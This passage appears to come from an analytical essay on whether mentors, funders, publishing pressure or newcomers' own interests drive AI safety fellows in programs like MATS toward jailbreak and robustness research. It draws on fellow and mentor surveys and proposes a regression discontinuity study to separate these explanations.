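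Much of the work could have been done without a program because access was cheap. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with models that anyone can use, and a determined programmer could have paid for the training runs in the latent adversarial training study. The larger expense was several months of living costs, which the programs covered. But David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, although the article notes that access varies even there. A newcomer who feels this way may choose a mentor at a developer for the access rather than for the mentor's subject.

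Popularity, publishing pressure and cheap access were much the same for every fellow in a cohort. They can help explain why robustness research grew after 2022, but not why Casper's fellows studied ways of training models while Neel Nanda's studied what happens inside them. Mentors and applicants' own interests varied between streams, so they are the main candidates for explaining that difference.

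### What fellows and mentors thought would have happened

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done that winter if the program hadn't existed. Their answers included:

- independent alignment research without a mentor (24 percent)
- work at a technology company outside alignment (21 percent)
- independent alignment research with a mentor (13 percent)
- classes (13 percent)

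At most 37 percent therefore expected to do independent alignment research. The figure could be lower, because MATS describes the question as single-choice in one place and as allowing several answers in another.

The survey had no question about which subject fellows would have studied without MATS, so it gives no direct evidence about robustness. As a rough estimate, if about 13 percent of the 63 fellows, or eight people, worked on robustness and answered like the others, about three of them would have done independent research without MATS. The other five would have been working, studying or doing something else. On these assumptions, MATS influenced whether most robustness fellows did research at all that winter, which is a bigger effect than changing their subject. However, robustness fellows may have been more likely than others to do independent research without MATS, because jailbreak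 research requires so little equipment.

Eight fellows expected to have a mentor even without MATS, including four undergraduates and three graduate students. One fellow would have joined the Astra Fellowship, or continued a PhD if Astra hadn't existed either. Some of the mentors would also have supervised newcomers in another program that winter. Another fellow expected to do "similar research but more independently and with less mentorship", which suggests that their interest didn't depend on the mentor.

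MATS also asked mentors how they would otherwise have spent their mentoring time. Of those who answered, 74 percent would have spent it on projects they were already pursuing outside MATS, and the other 26 percent would have spent some of it on projects they had no time for during the program. Most of these mentors therefore had research that would have continued without fellows. The fellows' questions may have come from that research, but MATS didn't ask about this, and a mentor can supervise work quite separate from their own projects.

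One MATS mentor said that a project on benchmarks for interpretability was getting done only because of the program. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said he had made progress on ideas he considered important but hadn't had time for. Both seem to have had a backlog of questions that fellows then took up. A third mentor guessed that without him there would have been two fewer fellows, but not necessarily the two he supervised, because at least one of them had an offer from another mentor. That fellow would have been at MATS either way and might have studied something else.

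These answers are weak evidence, partly because the fellows were guessing what they would have done that winter without the program. They answered at the start of the program, when they had accepted a place and probably stopped pursuing alternatives. Someone who planned to do independent research might have run out of money by February, and someone who expected to stay in a software job might have spent the evenings jailbreaking chatbots. Fellows and mentors may also have answered generously because the program was supporting them.

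MATS surveyed only people it had admitted. Of the 429 applicants, 366 didn't get in, and what they did that winter would have been a useful check on the fellows' predictions. Admitted fellows were probably better prepared and more committed than most applicants, so they may have been more able to work alone. Their answers can't be extended to newcomers in general. MATS recognized a similar problem in a survey about stipends, which couldn't include anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low.

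### Whose problems do fellows work on?

Some critics object more to where the mentors and money come from than to the mentors' influence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to the publication Transformer. Transformer also argues that a close-knit group of donors aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, funds much of the field's training, including MATS, and that research is therefore concentrated in a few small clusters. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also supported MATS.

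Hendrycks's complaint does not fit jailbreak research well. If developers' leaders did promote interpretability, they promoted a subject that competes with robustness for program slots. Hendrycks also has a stake in the comparison, because his nonprofit does robustness research. His complaint is more useful for suggesting how a company's leaders might influence grantmakers who share their views and, through them, the programs that decide which mentors to support.

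The projects in OpenAI's MATS stream are better evidence that developers have newcomers work on the developers' own problems. The possible projects MATS lists include universal jailbreaks and tests of defenses against abuse, such as identity checks and ways to catch people who use throwaway accounts. Another is turning safety research into working tools with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These are problems for a company that sells access to a model. A university mentor would be less likely to suggest them and would have trouble supervising them without the company's help.

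A fellow's job prospects may strengthen the effect. According to MATS's *Anthropic*, people in that company's stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Fellows who hope for such a job have a reason to choose a question the company cares about, even if the mentor leaves the choice open.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) raises a different worry, whether OpenAI's own program can replace in-house research. OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, which had worked on superalignment (controlling AI systems more capable than people) and readiness for advanced AI. The Next Web notes that the fellowship has outsiders work on safety questions at arm's length instead of rebuilding safety work inside the company. OpenAI describes the fellows' work as independent, but they have OpenAI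 staff as mentors, and the company prefers empirically grounded work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). That preference suits tests of a model's replies, which fellows can run without internal access.

Publication rules might narrow the questions further. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that the company's review of papers and blog posts influenced which projects staff were willing to take on. Fellows have some protection because they must produce a substantial output, but a mentor who expects trouble with a review may steer a fellow away from an embarrassing finding.

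Anthropic said openly in its 2024 announcement that outside collaborators had sped up progress toward its own safety priorities, and that safe AI development needed a diversity of perspectives. Since mentors lead the projects, in areas the company selects, that diversity probably comes more from who the fellows are than from which questions they ask. MATS recruits mentors from many employers, and a board of advisors helps choose them. MATS describes the board as independent and as part of a "chain of trust". These arrangements guard against one company dominating, though several advisors worked for developers or for nonprofits close to them.

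On jailbreaks, the developer's interests overlap a good deal with the public's. A method that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon benefits Anthropic and also everyone who might be attacked. Their interests overlap less on questions such as whether a model with weak safeguards should be on sale. Newcomers could also study robustness under mentors outside the companies. In winter 2023–24, the three mentors with recent work on attacks or safeguards were at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and the nonprofit Palisade Research. Perez's 2024 projects were more closely tied to a developer, because Anthropic paid several of the researchers and its staff supervised them.

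### A study that could separate the explanations

When MATS fills a mentor's slots from a ranked list, as it did for summer 2024, the last person to get an offer and the first to miss out are probably much alike, but only one gets the mentor. A researcher could measure the mentor's effect by comparing many such people across many mentors. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study selective schools.

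Let s be an applicant's score from a mentor, c the score at which the mentor's slots ran out, and Y a variable that is 1 if the applicant's main research over the next year is on robustness and 0 otherwise. The effect of an offer is then

τ = E[Y | s just above c] − E[Y | s just below c],

which is the share working on robustness just above the cutoff minus the share just below it.

An offer brings a stipend and colleagues as well as a mentor, so τ measures all of these together. To isolate the mentor, the study should also follow people who narrowly missed a robustness stream but joined another stream in the same program. They had similar money, time and access to models, but a mentor with a different subject. MATS's matching system for winter 2027, which uses rankings from both applicants and mentors, should produce such cases. The explanations predict different results:

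| Explanation | Missed a robustness stream, joined another stream | Missed a robustness stream, joined no program |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors decide | Takes up the new mentor's subject | Rarely works on robustness |
| Newcomers' own interests decide | Proposes a robustness project or returns to the subject later | Works on robustness about as often as people who got in |
| Publishing pressure decides | Turns to jailbreaks if they offer the quickest paper | Does the same if still trying to build a publication record |

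The study would need:

- each mentor's full ranking, number of slots and offers, including the offers applicants declined
- applicants' rankings of streams and a statement, written before any decision, of what they wanted to study
- a record of what everyone near a cutoff did for the next year or two, including people who left the field
- labels for the subject of their research from someone who doesn't know who got in

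MATS should already have much of the material in the first two items. Scores may be patchy for earlier cohorts, but rankings would be enough. One mentor in winter 2023–24 scored applicants in a spreadsheet because he knew at least one of them, and complained that this took a lot of time. The main gap is data on what happened to rejected applicants. MATS's publication tracker and the dataset of 647 fellows from nine programs cover only alumni. The dataset's compiler has asked for ideas on how to estimate what the fellows would have done without the programs. Tracing rejected applicants would require their consent, and those who had left the field might be the least likely to reply.

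The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If half of those just above the cutoff worked on robustness and a fifth of those just below it did, about 40 people on each side would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Shares of 30 and 20 percent would require about 290 on each side. If a cohort has five robustness mentors and the study uses the two applicants on each side of every mentor's cutoff, it gets ten people per side from each cohort. It would then need four cohorts to detect the larger effect and 29 to detect the smaller one, so only a strong influence would be detectable within a few years.

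Rejected applicants may also reach a similar mentor by another route. Conmy interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't take, and yeedrag joined Astra after a MATS stream didn't make an offer. The study should therefore compare people by whether they received an offer, whatever they did next. Any measured effect would then be smaller than the effect of having the mentor. The results would also describe only applicants near the cutoff, and a mentor's first choice may have firmer ideas about what to study than the person who got the last slot.

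Another test is to track applicants whose mentor withdrew. MATS advertised Perez as a mentor for winter 2023–24, but he wasn't on the final list. If his applicants went on to study jailbreaks as often as applicants to mentors who stayed, their interest probably didn't depend on him. A researcher would first have to check how many had followed him to Astra, which supported two of the jailbreak studies he worked on in 2024.
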